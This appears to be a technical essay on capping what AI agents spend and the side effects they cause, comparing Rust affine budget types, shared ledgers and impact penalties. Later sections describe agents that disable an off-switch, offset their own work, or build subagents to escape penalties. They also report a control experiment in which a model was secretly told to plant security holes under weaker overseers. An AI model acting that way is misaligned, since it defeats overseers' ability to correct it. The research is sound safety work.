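An affine value, which a program can use at most once, meets that need. A linear value is stricter, since the program must use it exactly once. A program can drop an affine budget with 90 dollars still in it, but it would have to hand a linear one back or close it explicitly.

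The programming language Rust enforces affine ownership in everyday code. As Rust's *Error code E0382* explains, a value has one owner unless its type is marked `Copy`. Assigning the value to a new variable moves it there, and so does passing it to a function. The compiler rejects any later use of the old name. Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* uses this rule for a small library that caps what agents spend on model calls. Adapted to the shop's dollars, it works like this:

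```
let (a, b) = budget.split(250)?;   // two budgets of 250; `budget` is used up
budget.spend(50)?;                 // rejected: `budget` was already split
let c = a.clone();                 // rejected: budgets have no copy operation
start_agent(a);                    // `a` moves to the first agent
start_agent(a);                    // rejected: `a` has already moved
```

Another operation, `merge`, consumes two budgets and returns their sum, so an agent that finishes early can give back what it didn't need.

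As with a Scala budget that holds an ordinary number, the compiler doesn't check the amount. `spend` subtracts at run time and returns an error if too little is left. The compiler guarantees only that no part of the program holds a second copy of the budget.

Khan chose affine over linear values because a dropped budget can only lead to underspending. Linear values would also require all error-handling code to dispose of its budget before stopping, as Move, a language for digital assets, does. The shop might still prefer linear values, because with affine ones, if the first agent crashes after paying out 60 dollars, the other 190 are lost and some customers wait unnecessarily.

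The guarantee has limits. Any code that can call the function for creating budgets can make a new one, so the library restricts that function to an approved list of files. Code that uses Rust's `unsafe` features, which switch off some of the compiler's checks, could forge a budget, and a typical agent project depends on more than a hundred outside packages that may contain such code. The compiler also enforces ownership only within a single process. An agent on another machine receives its budget as a number in a message, and a program can send the same message twice, which could duplicate the budget.

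### Overruns in practice

*Token Budgets* also catalogues 110 reports from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, dated 2023 to 2026. Khan counts 63 of them as confirmed overruns, 28 as gaps that the project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 as requests for a budget feature and 5 as borderline. In the most expensive case, one user reported about 2,150 dollars of unintended spending.

Khan sorted all 110 by cause:

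| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| retry loops | 27 |
| costs that users couldn't see or track | 22 |
| prompts that keep growing | 13 |
| growth in stored data | 13 |
| no working budget feature | 12 |
| delegation to several agents | 11 |
| cost settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| images and other media | 6 |

A second person sorted the reports independently and often disagreed with Khan about the cause. Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.84 for a simpler set of labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request). Those labels don't correspond exactly to the four groups above, so the figure of 63 still depends partly on Khan's judgement.

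Khan looked for projects with budget trouble, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are, but it does show that they recur in projects with different developers. The affine type is most relevant to the 11 delegation reports, the only ones that involve several agents drawing on one budget. None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, and a runtime cap would limit the damage from any of these causes, with or without affine values.

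### The delegation test

To find out what the affine type adds, Khan reproduced the fault behind the delegation reports. Three agents start at once under a shared cap, and each makes one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call costs 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), but the software estimates it at 31.

In the faulty version, each agent checks the shared counter before its call and adds the units it used afterwards. While the first agent waits for the model's reply, the other two check the counter, which still reads zero. All three then make their calls and use 69 units in total, exceeding the cap of 60. Two refund agents would make the same mistake if 50 dollars remained and both checked before either paid.

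The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time use the counter, together with a reservation that sets the estimated cost aside before the call. Khan compared five versions, with 30 runs of each:

| Version | Cap | Agents allowed to call | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
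| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan set the model to give the same answer each time. They show how the race can happen, but not how often it happens elsewhere. With a cap of 69 or more, the version without a lock would have stayed within the cap by luck, and its developer might never have noticed the fault.

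The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. The prompt in that version was much shorter and used 1 unit per call, so three calls could not have exceeded a cap of 60 even without a lock. The row is still useful because it shows that the lock let only one agent through.

A correctly locked Python counter keeps the budget as well as the affine type does. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust library, with no overruns in 30 runs. Rust's advantage is that the faulty version doesn't compile. Khan translated the mistake into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. This helps a team that might forget the lock, but it doesn't limit spending more tightly.

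An equal split can leave a small budget unused, as the third row shows. Each agent's share was 20 units, less than the estimate of 31, so none could start, even though the whole budget would have covered two calls. The locked counter allowed only one call. That call left 37 units, enough to reserve a second, but by then the software had turned the other agents away. A queue would have let one of them try again.

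### How much to reserve

The estimates have to be high to be safe, and other agents can't use the reserved money until the call ends. The standard estimator in *Token Budgets* uses the request's length in bytes and reserves roughly 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very high estimates raise the mean.

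An adaptive estimator lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer lowered the reservation to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to cover, because the provider also bills for reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't bound. Reservations for these calls were 12 to 40 times the cost.

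Refunds are easier, since the program knows the price before it pays. But suppose the shop reserves the full 50 dollars for each refund, pays out 30, and then returns the unused 20 to the budget. A single pool of 500 dollars covers 16 refunds, because 50 dollars remain after the fifteenth, enough to reserve one more. Two separate budgets of 250 dollars cover only seven refunds each, because the 40 dollars left in each are too little for another reservation. If the agents merge their leftovers, the resulting 80 dollars cover two more refunds, which brings the total back to 16.

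The library's limit on spending comes from a chain of inequalities. Write rᵢ for the amount reserved for call i, cᵢ for its actual cost and B for the cap. Then

Σcᵢ ≤ Σrᵢ ≤ B

Different parts of the system are responsible for different steps:

| Property | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| no code copies a budget or spends it twice | Rust's compiler |
| the reservations stay within the cap | a subtraction at run time |
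| each call costs no more than its reservation | the estimator, stable prices and the provider's limit on output |
| the reported cost is the true cost | trust in the provider |

Only the first row states a property of types. The second is simple arithmetic, and Khan supports the third with measurements. Khan leaves open whether the compiled program keeps every property of the source code.

A graded type would let the checker do the arithmetic before the program runs. If the first refund agent's program has type `T[5, 250, 0] ()`, the checker has already established that it fits within a half-budget of (10, 250, 0), so that program needs no subtraction at run time. The affine value becomes useful when the agent writes a second program, because the shop has to know that the second program isn't drawing on money already allotted to the first.

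### Reserving from a shared ledger

A system can keep the whole budget in one ledger instead of dividing it in advance, and require every agent to request an amount before acting. In Wei and Xiong's model, the ledger checks the remaining budget and reserves the amount in one atomic step, so no other request can come between the check and the reservation. If two agents try to book the one flight that a task permits, the ledger grants the first request and refuses the second.

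*Agent libOS* also distinguishes a preliminary check, which only tests whether an operation would fit within the budget, from a reservation, which sets the amount aside. The faulty Python version in Khan's test checked the budget but did not reserve the amount.

Wei and Xiong's budget theorem states that committed effects never exceed the task's budget B, however many agents share the task and whatever the timing or number of retries. The proof needs one invariant:

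reserved + committed ≤ B

The invariant holds at the start. The ledger grants a reservation only if the invariant will still hold afterwards, and completing an action merely turns a reserved amount into a committed one. A retry carries the same idempotency key as the original request, so the ledger counts it once.

The theorem explicitly assumes that reservations are atomic. The model also requires a ledger that refuses every request when it can't be reached, and services that either recognise repeated requests or can report what happened to them. For dollars, the proof also assumes, without stating it, that no action costs more than its reservation. Otherwise, replacing a reservation with the actual cost could push the total past B. The shop meets this condition with the 50-dollar cap inside `refund`.

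The budget covers only one task, so Wei and Xiong point out that an agent could split its goal into n tasks and get nB in total. If the shop opened a new task for each of six batches of complaints, its agents could pay out 3,000 dollars. The remedy is a second, shop-wide limit that carries over from one task to the next.

Microsoft also used a shared ledger to fix its bug. By default, each process reads a local copy of the total and updates the ledger just after the call. Microsoft describes this as low-overhead but only eventually consistent, so two processes can briefly act on an old total. A strict mode reads the shared record before every call, which adds a network round trip.

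A ledger and an affine type can work together. Khan added the budget library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and ran four agents at once from a shared pool of 5 cents, of which they spent 4. The affine type stopped each agent from reusing a reservation, while the pool enforced the cap. The pool handled requests in the order they arrived, and the agents got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Neither mechanism makes the division fair, so a shop that wants every customer group to get its share still has to split the budget.

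### Rules for dividing the money

*Agent Contracts* sets out rules for an agent that delegates work to others. The delegating agent holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent of the budget, and divides the rest equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each job, or by negotiation. Agents that finish under budget return the remainder to the pool.

With a 10 percent reserve, the shop would hold back 50 dollars and give each of its two agents 225. In the worst case, each agent pays four refunds of 50 dollars and has 25 left. The leftovers and the reserve then total 100 dollars, enough for the last two refunds. The shop can still pay every refund, but two customers have to wait until the others are done.

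The framework's central rule is a conservation law. Write bⱼ for agent j's share and cⱼ for what it uses. The law has to hold for every resource separately, and it combines two claims:

Σcⱼ ≤ Σbⱼ ≤ B

The shares must together fit within the budget, and each agent must stay within its share. Software can check the first condition when it divides the budget, but the second depends on what the agents do.

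In the framework's own test, three agents researched 50 topics under a joint limit of 100,000 tokens. Their shares added up correctly in every run, so the conservation law was never violated. Yet in one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor can count the tokens in a model call only when the call ends. A reserve of 10 to 15 percent would have been at most 15,000 tokens, too few to cover the extra 16,000.

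*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that splits token, tool-call and dollar budgets whenever one agent (the parent) hands work to another (the child). The library subtracts the child's share from the parent's budget, and if a resource is limited for the parent, the library also limits it for the child.

An early version, 0.0.3, accepted negative amounts. Suppose a parent with 500 dollars hands over a share of −100. The child gets −100 and the parent keeps 500 − (−100) = 600. The shares still sum to 500, so they would pass a check of the sum alone, although the parent can now spend 100 dollars too much. The same version also let agents carry on after their dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults. The Rust library avoids the first because it stores the amount in a type that cannot hold negative numbers.

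Concordat does these checks at run time and doesn't yet put budgets into types. It has no data on model prices, so the application has to report its own dollar costs. Sikaroudi's experiments test a different feature, a rule that the agent must get a customer's explicit "yes" before it changes a booking, so they provide no evidence about how well the budgets work.

With several layers of agents, each layer's spending must also count against the layers above it. *Agent libOS* charges every operation to the process that performs it and to all of that process's ancestors. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, takes a helper's limit out of its parent's remaining budget, then also deducts each of the helper's payments from the parent's budget. This counts the same dollar twice unless each payment also reduces the amount held for the helper. Double counting is safe but leaves less to spend.

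### When the sum breaks

A correct split can still fail after a lost message. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two agents, A and B, that may each make one payment:

| Event | Payments in the ledger | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| B makes its payment | 1 | 1 |
| A requests a payment, and the reply gets lost | 1, with 1 more reserved | 1 |
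| the controller assumes A has failed and releases its allowance to B | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the released allowance | 2 | 2 |
| A's payment goes through after all | 2 | 3 |

The ledger balances at the end, but three payments have left the account. The mistake was to treat a timeout as proof that the payment hadn't happened. An affine value wouldn't have prevented this, because no program copied anything.

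Zhu and Wang therefore require two kinds of conservation. First, every unit in the ledger must be available, in transit, reserved, held because its outcome is unknown, spent or written off, and these must add up to the amount issued. Second, every real payment must match exactly one ledger entry. If a payment's outcome is unknown, its allowance stays charged until the payment service confirms that the payment went through or proves that it didn't and never will. If neither ever happens, the shop writes the allowance off. In the example, B would have had to stop after one payment.

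Merging budgets can also count the same money twice. Suppose A and B both pass their results to a third agent, and both include a reference to the same unspent 50 dollars. If the third agent adds the two amounts, it gets a budget of 100 dollars. Rust's `merge` prevents this within one program because it consumes both budgets. Between machines, the ledger has to record where each unit came from. Zhu and Wang do this with credits that each have a single owner and a traceable history.

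Splitting a budget handles lost connections better than sharing it. If two agents can't reach each other or the ledger, no method can let both spend the same unassigned 50 dollars without risking a total of 100. Zhu and Wang prove this using the fact that an agent cut off from the others sees the same thing whether or not they have spent the money. An agent with its own half can keep working if it can still reach the payment service, but nobody can move its unused money elsewhere until the connection returns.

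Their safety proofs assume that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces these rules. They tested the design with a model checker, which explores the possible orders of events up to a fixed size, and with two real processes that they crashed deliberately. The tests didn't include language models or a deployed system.

Unreported costs are harder to handle because the ledger doesn't show that anything is wrong. Khan simulated a provider that reports only part of what it charges, with 1,000 sessions for each case. With accurate reports, no session exceeded its cap. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions exceeded their caps, and the average excess across all sessions was 13.9 percent. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138 percent. In that case, comparing the ledger with the true bill after every third call reduced the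 number of sessions over their caps to 593 and the average excess to 22.9 percent. The simulation is relevant to real systems because the catalogue's sources include four reports of missing or incorrect usage figures in one framework.

The shop can avoid depending on these reports by never releasing the unused part of a reservation. Each 30-dollar refund then uses up 50 dollars of the budget, so the shop is back to a limit of ten refunds. This doesn't help with effects that have no reservation, such as receipts that the payment company emails without the shop's knowledge.

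## Comparing a checked budget with a penalty on impact

If the refund agent fills the shop's server with temporary files until the website stops working, its grade can still be (10, 500, 0), because the budget doesn't count files. Impact penalties are deductions from an agent's reward, meant to cover such changes without listing them. Researchers developed these penalties for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

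Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that fits most proposals:

R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R(s) is the reward for the task in the current state s. The baseline b is the state the world would be in under some default behaviour, such as doing nothing, and d measures how far s is from b. λ is the weight of the penalty.

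### Relative reachability

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after one irreversible step, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose measuring how many other states the agent has cut off. Write Reach(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In a world without chance, this is γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps needed and γ is 1 or slightly less. If there is no route, it is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

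d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(b, y) − Reach(s, y), 0), summed over every state y

In one puzzle, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. The simple measure gives both pushes the maximum penalty because the agent can't restore the exact starting position after either one. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a higher penalty because that push rules out more positions of the box, and agents trained with this measure took the longer route.

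The choice of baseline matters just as much:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | What agents did in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world before the agent began | took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected the reward, then put it back |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | neither |

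If the baseline is the starting state, the agent incurs a penalty when the customer eats, because nobody can restore the dish. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is whole. It can escape that penalty by undoing its own work and letting the vase break, which is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because the agent is penalized only once for each action.

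The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase hasn't broken yet, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts of what happens if the agent does nothing more, one with its latest action and one without.

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline scored close to the optimum in all three puzzles. However, for each puzzle, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score that included the unwanted side effect. A designer who had such a score could put it directly into the reward.

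### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals in addition to the task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

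Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The method, called attainable utility preservation (AUP), works even with auxiliary goals chosen at random. A robot that breaks expensive equipment in a factory becomes worse at almost anything it might have to do there, including tasks its designer forgot to mention. In the crate test below, five random goals were enough.

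In these tests, reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can then achieve nothing else, so every auxiliary value drops to zero and, because of the division, the penalty for finishing is exactly λ. The task's reward is 1, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

| Test | Unwanted behaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
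| Options | pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Damage | bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Correction | disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Offset | putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

AUP passes the off-switch test because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and an agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more than one that accepts it. Relative reachability ignores gains. The version tested also used the inaction baseline, which explains its result in the vase test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains, so the differences in the table reflect these design choices more than the choice between measuring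 reachable states and achievable goals. The AUP agent that passed the off-switch test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead, while a version that learned without a model failed it.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Damage to green patterns counts as an unwanted side effect but does not affect the reward. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a small network that had learned to compress images of the game into one number.

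| Task | Unwanted side effects, compared with an agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

AUP reduced unwanted side effects in every task but did not eliminate them in any. A cruder penalty, which counted cells that differed from their starting state, did less damage than AUP in two of the three tasks without random cells. With that penalty, the agent usually earned no reward in the task with random cells, because the grid there changes regardless of what the agent does. AUP was also sensitive to the penalty's weight. At five times the standard value, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

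These were small networks trained from scratch in artificial environments. A language model that writes refund programs has no table of Q-values, and a shop has too many possible states to list.

### What the weight means

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem such a penalty solves. In their model, the agent starts out uncertain about its designer's true goal, and at each step there is a probability p that the designer reveals it. Until then, the agent should balance two things: the reward it can expect now, averaged over the possible goals, and how well it could still pursue each goal once it knows which is right. The weight on future ability is

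λ = p/(1 − p)

If p is 0.1, λ is about 0.11, and if p is 0.5, λ is 1. If correction never comes, λ is 0, because there is no reason to keep options open. On this account, the penalty protects the designer's chance to correct a mistake, so it gives no extra protection against harm that the designer would never correct.

AUP doesn't follow from the formula, because the formula counts gains in ability as good and AUP penalises them. To test whether AUP keeps options open, Turner and colleagues let agents act for ten steps and then gave them one of 1,000 random goals. The AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty on 78 percent of the goals in the crate puzzle, but on only 49 percent in the puzzle with the person. For random goals, this is good evidence that AUP keeps options open in the crate puzzle, but not in the puzzle with the person.

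### Adjusting the weight during use

A shop doesn't know p, so it still has to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed weight with one that changes after every decision. Their method, calibrated collective oversight, needs no Q-values and works with language models:

1. The main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of them is a safe default a₀, such as doing nothing.
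2. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, scores every action. The penalty Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)| adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default.
3. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ·Δ(a).
4. It observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a violation, and changes the weight from λ to λ + η(ℓ − α). Here α is the violation rate the user will tolerate and η is a step size.

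With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe decision lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe decisions therefore cancel the increase from one violation, which is a rate of one violation in twenty decisions.

Let λ̄ be the weight above which the penalty always outweighs any gain in utility, so that the system always picks the default. Overman and Bayati prove that after n decisions the average loss is at most

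α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the initial weight. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. If λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the extra term is 11/n. For α = 0.05, this gives at most 8.7 percent after 300 decisions and 5.4 percent after 3,000.

The main experiment used 300 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each bug, with low, medium and high effort, and the low-effort patch was the default. For half of the high-effort patches, on average, Sonnet was secretly instructed to plant a security hole. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed every patch, and each copy was given four random project files for context.

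| Rule | Patches with a planted hole | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rate followed the target closely, as the theorem predicts. Accepting a planted hole in one patch out of twenty brought a modest gain in usefulness, raising the fix rate by 2.3 percentage points. The table has no row for always choosing the medium-effort patch, which never contained a planted hole and might have fixed more bugs than the low-effort one.

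Adjusting the weight helped most when conditions changed. In one test, the chance of a malicious instruction jumped from 20 to 80 percent for a hundred bugs. With a target of 5 percent, the method let through 6.1 percent in that phase, against 18.2 percent for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. In a text adventure with ethical choices, the method with a target of 10 percent cut violations from 21.5 to 10.9 percent and lowered the average reward from 54 to 49 points. Overman and Bayati also compared the method with fixed-weight AUP in a grid where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. AUP did more harm than the method in the summer run (88 against 61) and less in the winter run (19 against 55), when it stood still for up to 33 steps in a row.

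The proof assumes that the default is harmless, that the system learns of every violation, and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. If every overseer scores an action the same as the default, no weight is large enough to stop it. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight falls after every safe decision, which loosens the restriction on actions until violations happen at about the permitted rate.

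### Two backups

A small example shows the difference between a checked budget and a penalty on impact. Suppose ten of the shop's archive files survive only as backups, two for each file, and the agent has to free up storage. A file's data is lost only if the agent deletes both of its backups.

If every deletion counts as 1 against the budget, the total doesn't reflect how many backups each file has left. A limit of zero forbids the harmless step along with the harmful one. A limit of ten lets the agent delete one backup of every file, but also both backups of five files. The shop could give each file its own entry with a limit of one, which works until a colleague deletes a backup by hand and the agent's one permitted deletion destroys the data.

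Under relative reachability, the penalty for deleting a backup depends on whether the other backup still exists. A file with up to two backups, A and B, has four possible states: both backups, only A, only B, or neither. If the agent can copy a backup, it can get from any of the first three states to every other state, but it can't leave the fourth. With γ = 1 and a stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0 for the first deletion, which cuts off no states, and 0.75 for the second, which cuts off three of the four.

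| Rule | First deletion | Second deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, agent can copy backups | 0 | 0.75 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.99, agent can copy backups | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, agent can't copy backups | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row is the reverse of what the shop wants. Without a way to copy, the first deletion permanently rules out two states ("both" and one of the single backups), while the second rules out only one more. The formula counts states without regard to which of them matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. An AUP designer could add the goal "be able to read the file", which adds a penalty of 0 for the first deletion and 1 for the second, before scaling. Both remedies tell the agent that the data is valuable, which a general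 measure of impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

With ten files, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined states. Losing the first file makes three quarters of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. Losing a second removes three quarters of what remains and adds only 0.19, and a third adds 0.05. Each further loss is therefore penalized less than the one before. The penalty is also only subtracted from the reward, so if λ is 1 and the freed space earns a reward of 1, the agent still gains 0.25 by deleting the last backup.

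### Grades that depend on the state

Types can track the number of backups too. A parameterised monad, one of the structures that Orchard and colleagues set out to unify, gives a computation two labels, one for the state it needs at the start and one for the state it leaves behind. Two computations fit together only if the first ends where the second begins:

```
bind : P(I, J) A → (A → P(J, K) B) → P(I, K) B
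```

For one archive file, the shop could declare:

```
delete_backup : () → P(two, one) Confirmation
copy_backup   : () → P(one, two) Confirmation
```

The check accepts a program that deletes, copies and deletes again, but it rejects one that deletes twice in a row, because the second delete call requires the state `two` and the state at that point is `one`.

Orchard and colleagues generalise this to category-graded monads, in which the grade is the transition itself and not just its endpoints. An ordinary graded monad is the special case with a single state, where any piece of code can follow any other. In their example, a lock protects shared memory, and a program can read or write only between taking the lock and releasing it. A new thread has to start and finish with the lock free, so if it takes the lock, it must release it.

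The same framework can assign an amount to each transition. The shop could count lost files, so that going from two backups to one counts as 0 and going from one to none counts as 1. Under a limit of zero lost files, the checker accepts the harmless deletion and rejects the harmful one. This reproduces the useful part of the stepwise penalty as a hard limit, and the tenth lost file counts as much as the first.

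The repair depends heavily on the model of the world behind the types. The compiler can't determine how many backups exist, so the program has to count them at runtime and delete only in the branch where the count is two. The count also has to stay correct until the deletion. A lock can guarantee this if everyone who deletes backups uses it, including anyone who deletes them by hand.

The states also have to mean what their names suggest. Two backups on the same failing disk give protection closer to that of one, and an unreadable backup gives none. Orchard and colleagues model a program logic in which each step carries an upper bound on the probability that its promised end state doesn't hold, and the bounds add up. If each remaining backup has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being unreadable, a figure somebody has to supply, the chance that any of the ten files is lost is at most 1 percent.

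### Known faults of impact penalties

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues add that such an agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would crash anyway if the agent did nothing. Choosing a better default, such as following the road, takes expert knowledge of each task. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the default in their software test, and the violation rate stayed between 9.8 and 11.1 percent, against a target of 10 percent. That is reassuring about the controller, but two of the three patches in that test were always safe.

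A second difficulty with baselines is that small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. If moving a chair eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a very different outcome from doing nothing. The penalty then either keeps the agent still or has a weight so low that the agent ignores real damage. The problem is worse for agents that predict better, because they foresee more of the differences. One proposed fix is to describe the world coarsely enough to hide trivial changes, but Lindner and colleagues argue that chaotic effects can show up in coarse descriptions too, and that an advanced agent might benefit from making its own description finer.

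**Offsetting.** The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt, but it also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With forecasts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and other colleagues later proposed allowing all offsetting and giving reward in every state where the task is complete, so that the agent gains nothing by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

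**Subagents.** If an agent with a stepwise penalty builds a second agent, the second agent then acts whether or not the first does anything, so its actions are part of the baseline and incur no penalty. AUP's auxiliary values also measure only what the first agent can achieve, so AUP would not penalize the second agent becoming very powerful if the first agent's abilities stayed the same.

One reply is that a penalty based on forecasts penalizes the first agent when it builds the helper. This is true if the forecast runs far enough ahead to include what the helper will do, but the agent is penalized only once, and a large enough reward outweighs any single penalty. Another reply is to measure what the agent and its helpers can achieve together, but then the designer needs a test for what counts as a helper, and the test has to cover programs, other companies' services and people.

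Typed programs avoid part of this problem because calls to other agents count towards the grade. But the refund agent could email a colleague and ask them to erase a customer's record, and the checker would count one email and no deletions.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Checked budget | Impact penalty with a fixed weight | Calibrated oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must specify | signatures for the tools and a limit for each entry | baseline, measure of deviation and weight | harmless default, overseers, a test for violations and a target rate |
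| Effects nobody foresaw | missed | penalised if they change reachability or auxiliary goals | penalised if they change an overseer's score |
| Kind of restriction | hard limit | trade-off against reward | trade-off, steered towards a target rate |
| Two pieces of work together | add the grades | assess the joint behaviour again | one running rate for the whole sequence |
| Guarantee | every accepted program stays within the limit, if the signatures are sound | none on the amount of harm | average loss near or below the target in the long run |

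The penalty's advantage is that it can cover effects the designer didn't foresee. An agent that fills the server's disk becomes less able to do almost anything on that server, so AUP would penalise it even if the designer had never thought about disks. But the agent's model has to predict that the disk will fill up. AUP needs a good forecast instead of a list of forbidden effects, and for a shop with customers, payment companies and colleagues, listing the tools is much easier than making that forecast.

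A budget works better than an impact penalty when the effects of several agents combine. Suppose two agents look at the same file at the same moment, and each deletes a different backup. Each compares its own deletion with doing nothing, while the other backup still exists, so each receives a penalty of 0 even though the two deletions together destroy the data. With a limit of one deletion for that file, the shop could give the allowance to only one agent.

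The two methods also give different kinds of guarantee. Setting the penalty's target rate to zero doesn't ban an effect. With α = 0 and the numbers used earlier, the theorem still allows a total loss of 11, which could be eleven erased customer records, before the weight is high enough. Starting with a high enough weight prevents all of these erasures, but the system then always chooses the default and never pays a refund. For `purge_record`, a budget limit of zero is simpler and stronger.

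The penalty is more useful for choices within the budget. If the type checker accepts both a program that reports the customers it left out and one that silently drops them, overseers could compare the two, with the empty program as the default. The budget would cap the worst case, and the calibrated weight would influence which program runs.

### Using impact to set prices

An impact measure could also supply the numbers in effect signatures. The shop would run each tool in a simulation, compute the penalty for a call, and add it to the signature as a fourth entry beside emails, dollars and deletions. This would replace the severity levels that people assign to tools by hand.

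The arithmetic is partly on its side. For any two changes x and y,

max(x + y, 0) ≤ max(x, 0) + max(y, 0)

If the world changes only when the agent acts, the stepwise penalties of relative reachability add up to at least the loss over the whole run, so their sum is an over-approximation, as a sound grade requires. The same holds for AUP's absolute differences between states if they are not scaled. This guarantee fails once other people change the world too, because the baseline then moves between steps.

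The shop would lose several things in exchange. A signature assigns each tool one grade, which has to cover the worst state. Every backup deletion would get a grade of 0.75, including the harmless one, and the advantage over a fixed grade would disappear. State-dependent grades could restore it, but someone would have to declare the states.

The impact assigned to each call would also be an estimate, because AUP learns its values from experience, and a learned value can be too low. An average error that is acceptable in training would make a signature unsound, and the checker could not detect it. To be safe, the shop would need a proven upper limit on a call's impact in every state, which is harder to get than a 50-dollar cap.

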